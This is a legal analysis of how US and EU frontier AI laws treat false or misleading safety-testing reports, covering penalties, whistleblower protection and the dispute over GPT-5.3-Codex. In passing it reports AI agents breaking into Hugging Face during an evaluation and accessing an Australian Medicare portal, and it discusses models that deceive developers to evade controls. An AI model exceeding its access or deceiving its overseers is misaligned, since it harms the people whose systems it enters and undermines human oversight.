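# Legal liability and whistleblower protection when AI developers misreport safety testing

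## What developers report about safety testing, and to whom

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or evading the developer's controls. The companies run most of these tests themselves and report the results to the public and, increasingly, to governments. Few outsiders can repeat the tests, so regulators, customers and legislators mostly depend on the reports being true.

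A safety report is any statement by a developer, published or sent to an authority, about how it tested a model for danger, what it found or what it did in response. Misreporting means making a safety report that is false or misleading by omission. American developers published such reports mostly by choice until January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. The law was a compromise reached after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, whereas SB 53 lets developers do the testing and gives the state information about it. CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), described SB 53 as requiring transparency in place of regulatory control.

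### From test to report

A developer that wants to release a newly trained model has already written the rules for testing it. These rules are in its safety framework, which describes how the company assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). The American laws define catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that commits cyberattacks or other serious crimes on its own, or a model that escapes human control.

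The developer's staff then run the tests, and doing this properly requires more than chatting with the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and publishes a guide to the frontier laws, lists what an evaluation team should have under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The developer controls nearly everything on the list. The team may need a version of the model with few guardrails, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. It may also need the model's written reasoning, information about the training data, and earlier test results. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, along with enough computing power and staff.

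Companies that have signed the EU Code should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months afterwards for their most capable ones. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), an earlier edition of METR's guide, notes an exemption for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". American state law requires less. The developer must disclose how far third parties took part in assessing the model, and may report that none did. CalMatters reported that in September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways of making outside evaluators compulsory.

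The developer also mostly decides who writes up the results and who approves them. The EU Code requires a company to describe how it divides responsibility for assessing and reducing risk among its own people. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would require a company to explain in its framework how it reviews its results before it releases a model or uses it internally. Both leave the decision to the company, so the executives who approve a report can also be the ones who want to sell the model.

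The state laws require the company to publish its report before or at release. People outside the company may therefore get the report on the product's dangers on the same day as the product.

### The kinds of safety report

The most familiar kind of report is the document that accompanies a model's release, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card and the American laws call a transparency report. Under these laws, a large developer must use it to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments its framework calls for, give the results, and describe how third parties were involved and what other steps it took under the framework. The EU equivalent is a model report, which the developer sends to the European Commission's AI Office before the model reaches the EU market. The EU requires more of the developer, who must justify in the report why the model's risks are acceptable. The public gets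 a summary only if, and to the extent that, one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

A safety framework consists mostly of promises about future conduct. SB 53 makes those promises binding, and a developer that breaks them can be fined. A framework can also become untrue if the company quietly stops doing what it describes.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. Internal use matters because a company can use a model for its own research before release, when no system card exists yet. Officials may be the only people outside the company who read the summary, which is still based on the developer's own assessment.

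California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. Under the EU Code, the limit ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

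California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury resulting from loss of control or from unauthorised access to the model's weights, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Kodama and Chen point out that deception does not count if it occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

The gap became apparent in July 2026, when an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model. SB 53 did not cover the breach, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but a developer that keeps quiet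 about an incident outside the definition breaks no incident-reporting rule. The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents is wider and includes loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

### The laws and bills

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same scope.

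The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, though the AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it. Much of the detail of the EU duties comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it. Meta declined and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

The FRONTIER Act would add a spending test. The bill defines a large developer as one that has taken in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company that spends heavily but sells little could avoid most of SB 53's requirements and still count as large under the FRONTIER Act.

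Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As proposed, it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning how they disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, Broadband Breakfast reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 Trahan was reworking the bill to override only the weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

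The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who disclose security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to specific dangers. It would impose no reporting duties on developers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that he tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and that it was still pending in November. Obernolte's House version had not had a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Both federal bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

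| Law or bill | Who it covers | What goes to whom | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework and transparency report to the public; internal-use risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 1, 2026 | METR |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with a more detailed framework; incident reports to the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | METR |
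| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit; incident reports to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | METR |
| EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 operations, with exceptions | Under the Code: framework, model report and incident reports to the AI Office | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | METR |
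| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Framework and transparency report to the public; internal-use risk summaries and incident reports to the Commerce Department | Bill, under revision | U.S. House of Representatives; Lau and colleagues |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460 in the House) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | No reporting duty | Bill, pending | Legal 500; Broadband Breakfast |

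### Why insiders matter

All these reporting duties depend on information that the developer holds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested the month he vetoed SB 1047, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including testing before release, and proposed a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an application of that approach, in which companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies have the power to check their claims.

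A developer's claims about safety testing can be checked only against other information about the tests. Suppose a team tests three versions of a model for help with biological weapons. Two stay below the danger threshold in the company's framework, but the third, which has the fewest guardrails, exceeds it. The transparency report describes only the first two results. The engineer who ran the third test would notice the omission on first reading, but other readers, including officials who receive the same text, would have no reason to suspect it. An outside evaluator who tested only the released version might even confirm what the company wrote.

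Auditors could narrow this gap, but the rules for them are new. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether a developer followed its own framework and published the required reports. The auditor will get the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which METR stresses covers procedure and does not judge whether the models are safe. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having a licensed outside organisation assess very large developers' risk controls at least every six months.

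California passed two laws in 2026 that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, argued that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that requiring companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment was still only a recommendation when Newsom published his advisers' proposals on November 18.

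For now, employees may be the only people who can compare a report with the tests it describes, though an employee who ran one set of tests may not know what happened in another. Many have also had reason to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion article by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), describes the open letter of June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" the public. The signatories complained of broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. SB 53 has partly changed this because a false statement about catastrophic risk can now itself break the law, so an employee who exposes one has a stronger claim to protection than the signatories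 had.

Lawmakers can respond to misreporting in four ways. They can make it a crime, so that prosecutors can charge the company or the people who run it. They can let regulators investigate developers and seek civil penalties, which are fines without a criminal charge. They can require companies to have an internal channel through which employees can report concerns, sometimes anonymously. They can also forbid companies to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish employees for disclosing what they know. Prosecutors and regulators can act only after someone notices that a report is false, and in most cases that will have to be someone inside the company.

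## What counts as a false safety report

Whether a safety report breaks the law depends on what the developer stated, what the developer knew and whether the error is material. An error is material if it could affect the decision of someone relying on the report. Most of the frontier laws excuse honest mistakes, within limits.

### The wording of the laws

California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances".

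The bans also cover statements outside official documents, so a company could breach SB 53 if an executive misdescribes a test in an interview. But the civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law without facing that penalty.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same test almost word for word. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, as described by National Law Review, forbade developers to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents produced under the Act. Legislators later removed "knowingly", which makes a violation easier to prove, and extended the ban to statements made outside those documents. They also removed "omissions" and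 added the good-faith exception, both of which help developers.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, sets a different test. Under section 4(e), a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject that its transparency report must cover. The error does not have to be material, so even a release date the developer knows is wrong would count. But section 4(e) applies only to transparency reports, so it would not cover a lie in a safety framework, an incident report or a confidential summary of internal use.

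Section 4(e) also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, although it is hard to see how a developer could knowingly make an inaccurate statement in good faith. Perhaps the drafters had deliberate simplifications in mind, such as rounded figures. A court might read "knowingly" as applying only to inaccurate statements. A developer could then breach the section by accidentally giving a false impression, and the exception would protect developers who had acted reasonably and in good faith.

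The bill is stricter about the report in which a very large developer would have to tell the Commerce Department how it responded to each independent assessment of its risk controls. The developer could face a penalty for any "material misrepresentation or omission" in that report, and the penalty provision does not include the word "knowingly" or a good-faith exception. The outside assessor would breach the bill only by knowingly misrepresenting something.

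In the European Union, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in answer to a formal request. Because the article covers incomplete information, the Commission can object to a gap without showing that it misled anyone. There is no separate good-faith exception, but a developer that was honest and careful would not have been negligent.

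| Law or bill | Statements covered | Must the error be material? | State of mind | Good-faith exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about their frameworks | Yes | No need to prove knowledge | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | Transparency reports | No | Knowledge | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
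| FRONTIER Act, section 5(p) | Very large developers' responses to independent assessments | Yes | Not specified | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information that the Commission requests | Not specified | Intent or negligence | No |

None of the American texts defines a material error or specifies whose decision it has to affect. A customer choosing a coding tool may not care about a borderline result on biological weapons that would alarm a public health official.

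### Six ways a report can go wrong

The simplest case is a false statement, such as a system card claiming that outside experts spent four weeks testing a model when they spent four days. In California, the attorney general would have to prove what the company stated, what actually happened and that the difference was material. Under section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act, the government would not need to prove materiality but would have to show that the company knew the claim was false. That could be difficult if one employee arranged the tests and another wrote the report without seeing the schedule. The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

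A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a developer might write that a model refused all requests for help with a pathogen but leave out that testers had asked only in English. The state laws no longer mention omissions, but the word "misleading" is broad enough to cover a true statement that gives the wrong picture because it leaves something out. The attorney general would have to identify the statement, the missing fact and the difference that fact would have made.

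Complete silence is harder to punish, because there is no statement to call misleading. SB 53 partly deals with this. A large developer that leaves out a required summary of its risk assessments can be penalized for failing to publish a compliant report, even if it misled nobody. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would go further by making it a violation to "omit a material fact" from a certification that the developer sends to the attorney general.

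A developer can also mislead by choosing which results to report. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one of ten attempts, and the developer publishes only the nine refusals. At a 10% failure rate, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one dangerous answer, if each attempt is independent. To prove selective reporting, the attorney general needs the full list of tests. The developer may have had a good reason to exclude the tenth result, such as a software fault that spoiled the run. Its records would have to show when it rejected the run and whether it applied the same standard to runs with reassuring results.

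A late report can be accurate, so the dispute is usually about when the reporting period began. California's 15-day period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour period can begin as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its official conclusion. The authorities have to prove that the event met the legal definition of an incident and that the developer missed the deadline, but not that it did so intentionally.

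A promise about future testing is hard to treat as a false statement, because it was not false when made if the company meant to keep it. SB 53 therefore makes it a separate violation for a large developer to break its own framework. The attorney general would need to prove only what the framework required and that the developer did not do it. The good-faith exception covers the bans on false statements but not this duty. On the wording alone, a developer's honest belief that it was following its framework would therefore be no defence, though it might persuade a court to treat the violation as less severe.

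SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks. During that time, the public may be relying on a promise the company has already dropped. The law does not make clear whether the company must keep that promise until it publishes the change.

The good-faith exception protects a developer that makes an honest error only if its statement was also reasonable. If a faulty script miscounts a model's refusals and two reviewers miss the fault, the company has a strong case. If nobody checked the script, the company may have been honest but not reasonable. The state laws do not specify which side must prove good faith.

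They also do not expressly require a developer to correct a transparency report when it later finds a mistake. The exception depends on whether the developer acted in good faith when it made the statement. If a company publishes a report in January, discovers an error in March and leaves the report online until June, it could argue that it made the statement only once, in January. The attorney general could reply that the company repeats the statement for as long as it keeps the report online, and the wording supports either reading.

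### Four invented cases

The table below applies these tests to a large developer. It assumes that the year is 2028, when all the state duties will be in force, and that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as proposed in July 2026.

| Case | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests an earlier version and presents the results as those of the released model | Violation if the change could matter to the risk, unless the developer honestly and reasonably believed that the results still applied | Violation if the developer knew that the results came from a different version | Violation if the developer gives the results to the Commission on request and was at least negligent |
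| The developer tests weakly and calls the testing thorough | Possible violation, depending on what readers would understand by "thorough" | Violation if the developer knew that it was giving a false impression | Violation if the Commission asks how the developer tested and gets the same description |
| The developer leaves out one bad result in ten | Violation if the result is material; the report may also fail to summarise the results as the law requires | Violation if the developer knew that the report gave a false impression; section 4(d) also calls for the results of "each" assessment | Violation if the Commission asks for the results and the developer intentionally or negligently leaves one out |
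| The framework promises a test that the developer does not run | Violation of the duty to follow the framework, even if the developer makes no false statement | No violation unless the report knowingly suggests that the test took place; section 4(a) separately requires the developer to follow its framework | No violation unless the developer misinforms the Commission about the test |

Testing an earlier version is not always improper, because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release and can't repeat every test after every change. SB 53 does not specify how much a model may change before an old assessment no longer counts. A careful developer would state which version it tested and what changed afterwards. Readers could then judge how much the changes matter, and the company would face little risk under the ban on misleading statements.

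Describing weak testing as thorough is probably the hardest of the four to prosecute, because thoroughness is a matter of judgment and the company can find experts who agree with it. The attorney general's case is stronger if the report gives details, because a claim that testers had full access for twenty days is either true or false. A developer that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to call its testing thorough without giving such details.

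### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that, under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated "high" without safeguards in place. The company listed several safeguards for this model, including automated monitoring and a trusted access programme for its advanced capabilities.

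The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires these safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. They are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had introduced them before the release.

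OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." It pointed to the system card it had published with the model, where it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

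Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

Some outside evidence supports each side. A commentary on the revised framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That fits the Midas Project's reading but does not rule out a second condition.

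Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test of GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking skills, gives some support to OpenAI's view of the model. The model scored 86% on short network security tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios, because it repeatedly lost track of its reasoning between stages. But Irregular was testing attacks on computer systems, and a coding model might be able to work alone for much longer on ordinary software.

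SB 53 imposed two duties on OpenAI, and the company's honesty matters to only one of them. First, OpenAI had to follow its own framework. If the framework required safeguards against misalignment for every model with a high cybersecurity rating, and OpenAI did not have them, it broke the law even if it sincerely read the text another way. Second, it had to avoid making misleading statements about its compliance. For this duty, OpenAI could rely on the good-faith exception, and its argument that the wording was ambiguous would help show that its reading was reasonable.

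If the explanation in the system card added a new condition to the framework, rather than only clarifying what it had always meant, it was arguably a material change. OpenAI then had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not specify who should interpret a framework when its author and its readers disagree. If courts accept any interpretation that a company can plausibly defend, companies will benefit from writing unclear rules.

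A court may never decide these questions in this case. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and in February 2026 a representative of the office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia that one of the company's agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, raises the problem of late reporting. A government can't close a security hole or find out whose records an intruder saw until it knows about the intrusion. But a developer needs time to reconstruct what its agent did, and a hasty notice may be wrong. This justifies a short delay better than a long one, since the company can send a brief warning and fill in the details later.

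No frontier AI law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Access to a portal does not normally injure anyone, so under SB 53 it would probably count as an incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, and reports under the EU Code go to the AI Office.

The FRONTIER Act's wider definition of an incident would cover more cases of this type, but its section on incident reports does not require anyone to inform a foreign government.

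More general laws leave a similar gap. CNA, an Asian news broadcaster, explained in September 2026 that American companies have no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people after breaches that expose certain personal data. Neither rule is designed to warn a foreign government that an American company's agent has entered its systems. Australian privacy law generally puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which for Medicare is the government.

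Silence during the delay was therefore probably not misreporting under SB 53. However, if a developer knew of such an intrusion and published a statement about its control over its agents without mentioning it, that statement could be misleading, provided it concerned the management of catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, might also have a case. CNA noted that the agency's powers over deceptive practices could extend to a company that conceals known security weaknesses.

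### Vague wording and redactions

Developers can give readers the wrong idea without writing anything false. A report that testers "found no significant risk" is accurate even if the tests were too weak to find one. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". A hurried reader might conclude that the model lacks them, but the statement covers only its performance in certain tests. The spokesperson did say in the same sentence that the tests were proxies.

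Companies can also define a familiar term in an unfamiliar way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk. A developer using OpenAI's definition could truthfully report that its model poses no risk of severe harm even if the model might help someone kill 500 people, which the law would treat as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI explains the definition in a footnote and says its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but someone who reads only a report's conclusion would not know this.

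Whether such a statement is unlawful depends on which reader the court has in mind. An expert would look up the definition and might not be misled, but a member of the public probably would be. SB 53 requires developers to publish these documents for everyone.

Vague promises cause a different problem, because it is almost impossible to prove that a developer broke them. For example, a promise to carry out "appropriate testing" is much harder to enforce than a promise to run a particular test on every model. California's SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its testing and safeguards. New York's more demanding law requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may allow the state's attorney general to challenge a vague framework for not complying with the law. In California, penalizing companies for breaking specific promises may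 encourage them to make fewer of them.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 also allow developers to redact parts of what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. An unredacted account of how a model helped testers make a pathogen, for example, could help a criminal do the same.

But the developer chooses what to redact, and dangerous results often have the best case for secrecy. Suppose a developer describes nine reassuring tests in full and redacts the tenth because it concerns a biological weapon. The redaction may be lawful and every visible sentence may be true, but readers would form too favourable a view of the model if they assumed that the hidden test resembled the others.

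The main protection against misleading redactions is that the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. A note that the company has withheld a result above its danger threshold would warn readers without helping criminals. However, the developer must give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it may be able to omit the note too. None of the three state laws expressly allows a redaction to make the rest of a report misleading, so an attorney general could argue that a developer that removes a bad result but keeps a reassuring summary has made a misleading statement.

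Officials can make that argument only if they know what was redacted. The state laws require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but not to send it to the state when they publish. The FRONTIER Act would require them to give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. It would also permit redactions to protect a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that the state laws do not list separately. In Illinois, auditors will be able to read the unredacted documents starting in 2028, but the attorney general will have a right to see only a redacted version of the auditor's report.

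## Criminal penalties for false safety reports

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois provide only for civil penalties, so a prosecutor who wants to charge someone over a false safety report has to rely on older criminal laws. President Trump suggested in September 2026 that existing authorities already provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). For misreporting, he is about half right, because federal law sets severe penalties for lies to federal agencies and investors but hardly covers a lie that a developer tells only to the public.

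### The crimes that already exist

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | The defendant knowingly and willfully lied about, or concealed, a material fact in a matter within federal jurisdiction | 5 years in most cases | Statements with no federal matter behind them, including most reports to a state |
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | The defendant used interstate electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property through material lies | 20 years in most cases | Lies that are not meant to get anyone's money or property |
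| Securities fraud (15 U.S.C. 78j(b) and 78ff) | The defendant willfully deceived someone about a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities | 20 years | Lies that would not matter to an investor |
| Falsifying records (18 U.S.C. 1519) | The defendant knowingly falsified, hid or destroyed a record, intending to obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years | Records that someone falsifies only to deceive the public or a state |
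| False certification (18 U.S.C. 1350) | A chief executive or finance chief certified a company's periodic financial report, knowing that it did not meet the legal requirements | 10 years, or 20 if willful | Companies that do not file such reports, and documents such as system cards |

Section 1001 does not require an oath, so a false statement in an email or a meeting can violate it. Its test of materiality is also clearer than the one in the frontier laws. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court described a material statement as one that could naturally influence the decision of the body that receives it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the agency believed the lie. But a person who stays silent is usually not liable unless some law required them to speak. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned an official's concealment convictions because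 he had no such duty.

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the company writes on its blog that the tests found no such ability. Section 1001 does not apply, because the company has not made the statement in any federal matter. If a Commerce Department scientist who is studying the model then asks about the tests, and an executive emails her the same sentence, the executive has probably committed a crime that carries up to five years in prison. If the company then includes the sentence in the documents for a share sale, it may also have committed securities fraud.

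If the company sends the sentence to California's Office of Emergency Services in its confidential risk summary, section 1001 again does not apply, unless the summary is also part of a federal matter. California's perjury law would not apply either, because SB 53 does not require anyone to sign the summary under penalty of perjury. Filing a false "instrument" with a public office is also a felony in California, but it is unclear whether a risk summary counts as one.

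The law treats the blog post and the email differently partly because the agency has to act on what it is told, and partly because the First Amendment can protect false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down on First Amendment grounds a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. The leading opinion contrasted that law with section 1001 and the perjury laws, which protect the work of government. A law against knowingly false system cards would have a better chance of being upheld than the medals law did, because system cards help to sell a product and misleading advertising has little constitutional protection. A developer would still argue that a system card is closer to a scientific paper than to an advertisement.

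A false safety report published online could fall under the wire fraud statute because it travels over the internet, but prosecutors would have difficulty proving that the company was after money or property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the theory that depriving someone of information they need to make an economic decision is enough for fraud. People who worry too little because they read a false system card have therefore not lost anything the statute protects.

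Under *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), prosecutors can bring a fraud case if a material lie induced the victim to hand over money, even if the victim suffered no net financial loss. A hospital that buys access to a model because of a false safety claim could therefore be a victim even if the model works well. Prosecutors would have to show that safety testing mattered to the purchase, which is easier when the buyer is a hospital than when it is someone who wants help writing a cover letter.

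Securities fraud law covers shares in private companies as well as public ones, so it can apply to a developer that isn't publicly traded. Silence is again hard to prosecute. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), a civil case, that a company does not break the main anti-fraud rule by omitting information unless the omission makes something it said misleading.

Section 1519 may fit misreporting best, because it covers documents that never leave the company. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron. An engineer who deletes a bad run from a test log because he expects the Commerce Department to ask for the log could break this law even if no investigation has begun. He probably would not break it if he deleted the run only to make the system card look better.

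Section 1350, enacted in 2002, exposes executives to prison if they knowingly certify a false financial report. A false account of safety testing would matter only if it made the company's annual or quarterly report unlawful, for example by misdescribing the risks to its business. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove what the signer knew, and a signature alone does not prove that. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged with false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

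If a model itself does something criminal, prosecutors could also argue that its developer "recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct to occur", as CNA explained in September 2026. The charge would concern the failure to control the model, and a false safety report would be evidence that the company knew about the danger. Prosecutors could not use this argument when a false report concerns a model that has not yet done anything criminal.

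### California's perjury clause

California came close to adopting a more direct penalty in 2024. Early versions of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill's safety requirements. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certificate, which would have gone to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant willfully declared a material statement to be true while knowing it was false.

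Investors and start-up founders who opposed the bill warned that engineers could go to jail if somebody misused their models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that this misrepresented the clause, and he was right about the text. An engineer who did not sign the certificate made no sworn statement, and an officer who signed it honestly but turned out to be wrong did not commit perjury.

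The critics argued more convincingly that the officer would be signing a prediction. The early bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not enable catastrophic harm, which meant predicting the effects of a technology that its makers do not fully understand. A chief executive who certifies accounts is mostly describing past events. An officer with private doubts about the prediction might reasonably have feared that a prosecutor would later present them as proof of lying, and would have had less to fear if they had never asked the testers any questions.

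In August 2024, legislators removed the perjury clause from California's SB 1047, leaving only civil penalties. They also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Because the perjury clause had already been removed, the veto is little evidence of whether he would have accepted that clause.

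Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was never as strict. In a September analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed amendments that added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Within about a year, the maximum penalty in a California bill for lying about compliance had fallen from prison to a fine that a large developer could easily pay.

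### What the FRONTIER Act would make criminal

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, a developer that knowingly publishes a false transparency report would face only a civil penalty. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the only crime the bill creates is willfully violating an emergency order or willfully getting someone else to violate one (section 8(m)(3)). The penalty is up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of bills in Congress by the law firm Steptoe, summarises the bill more broadly as one that "criminalizes willful violations", which could be misread as including false safety reports.

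An emergency order is an instruction from the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It can cover training and internal use as well as public release. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which ordinarily lasts up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

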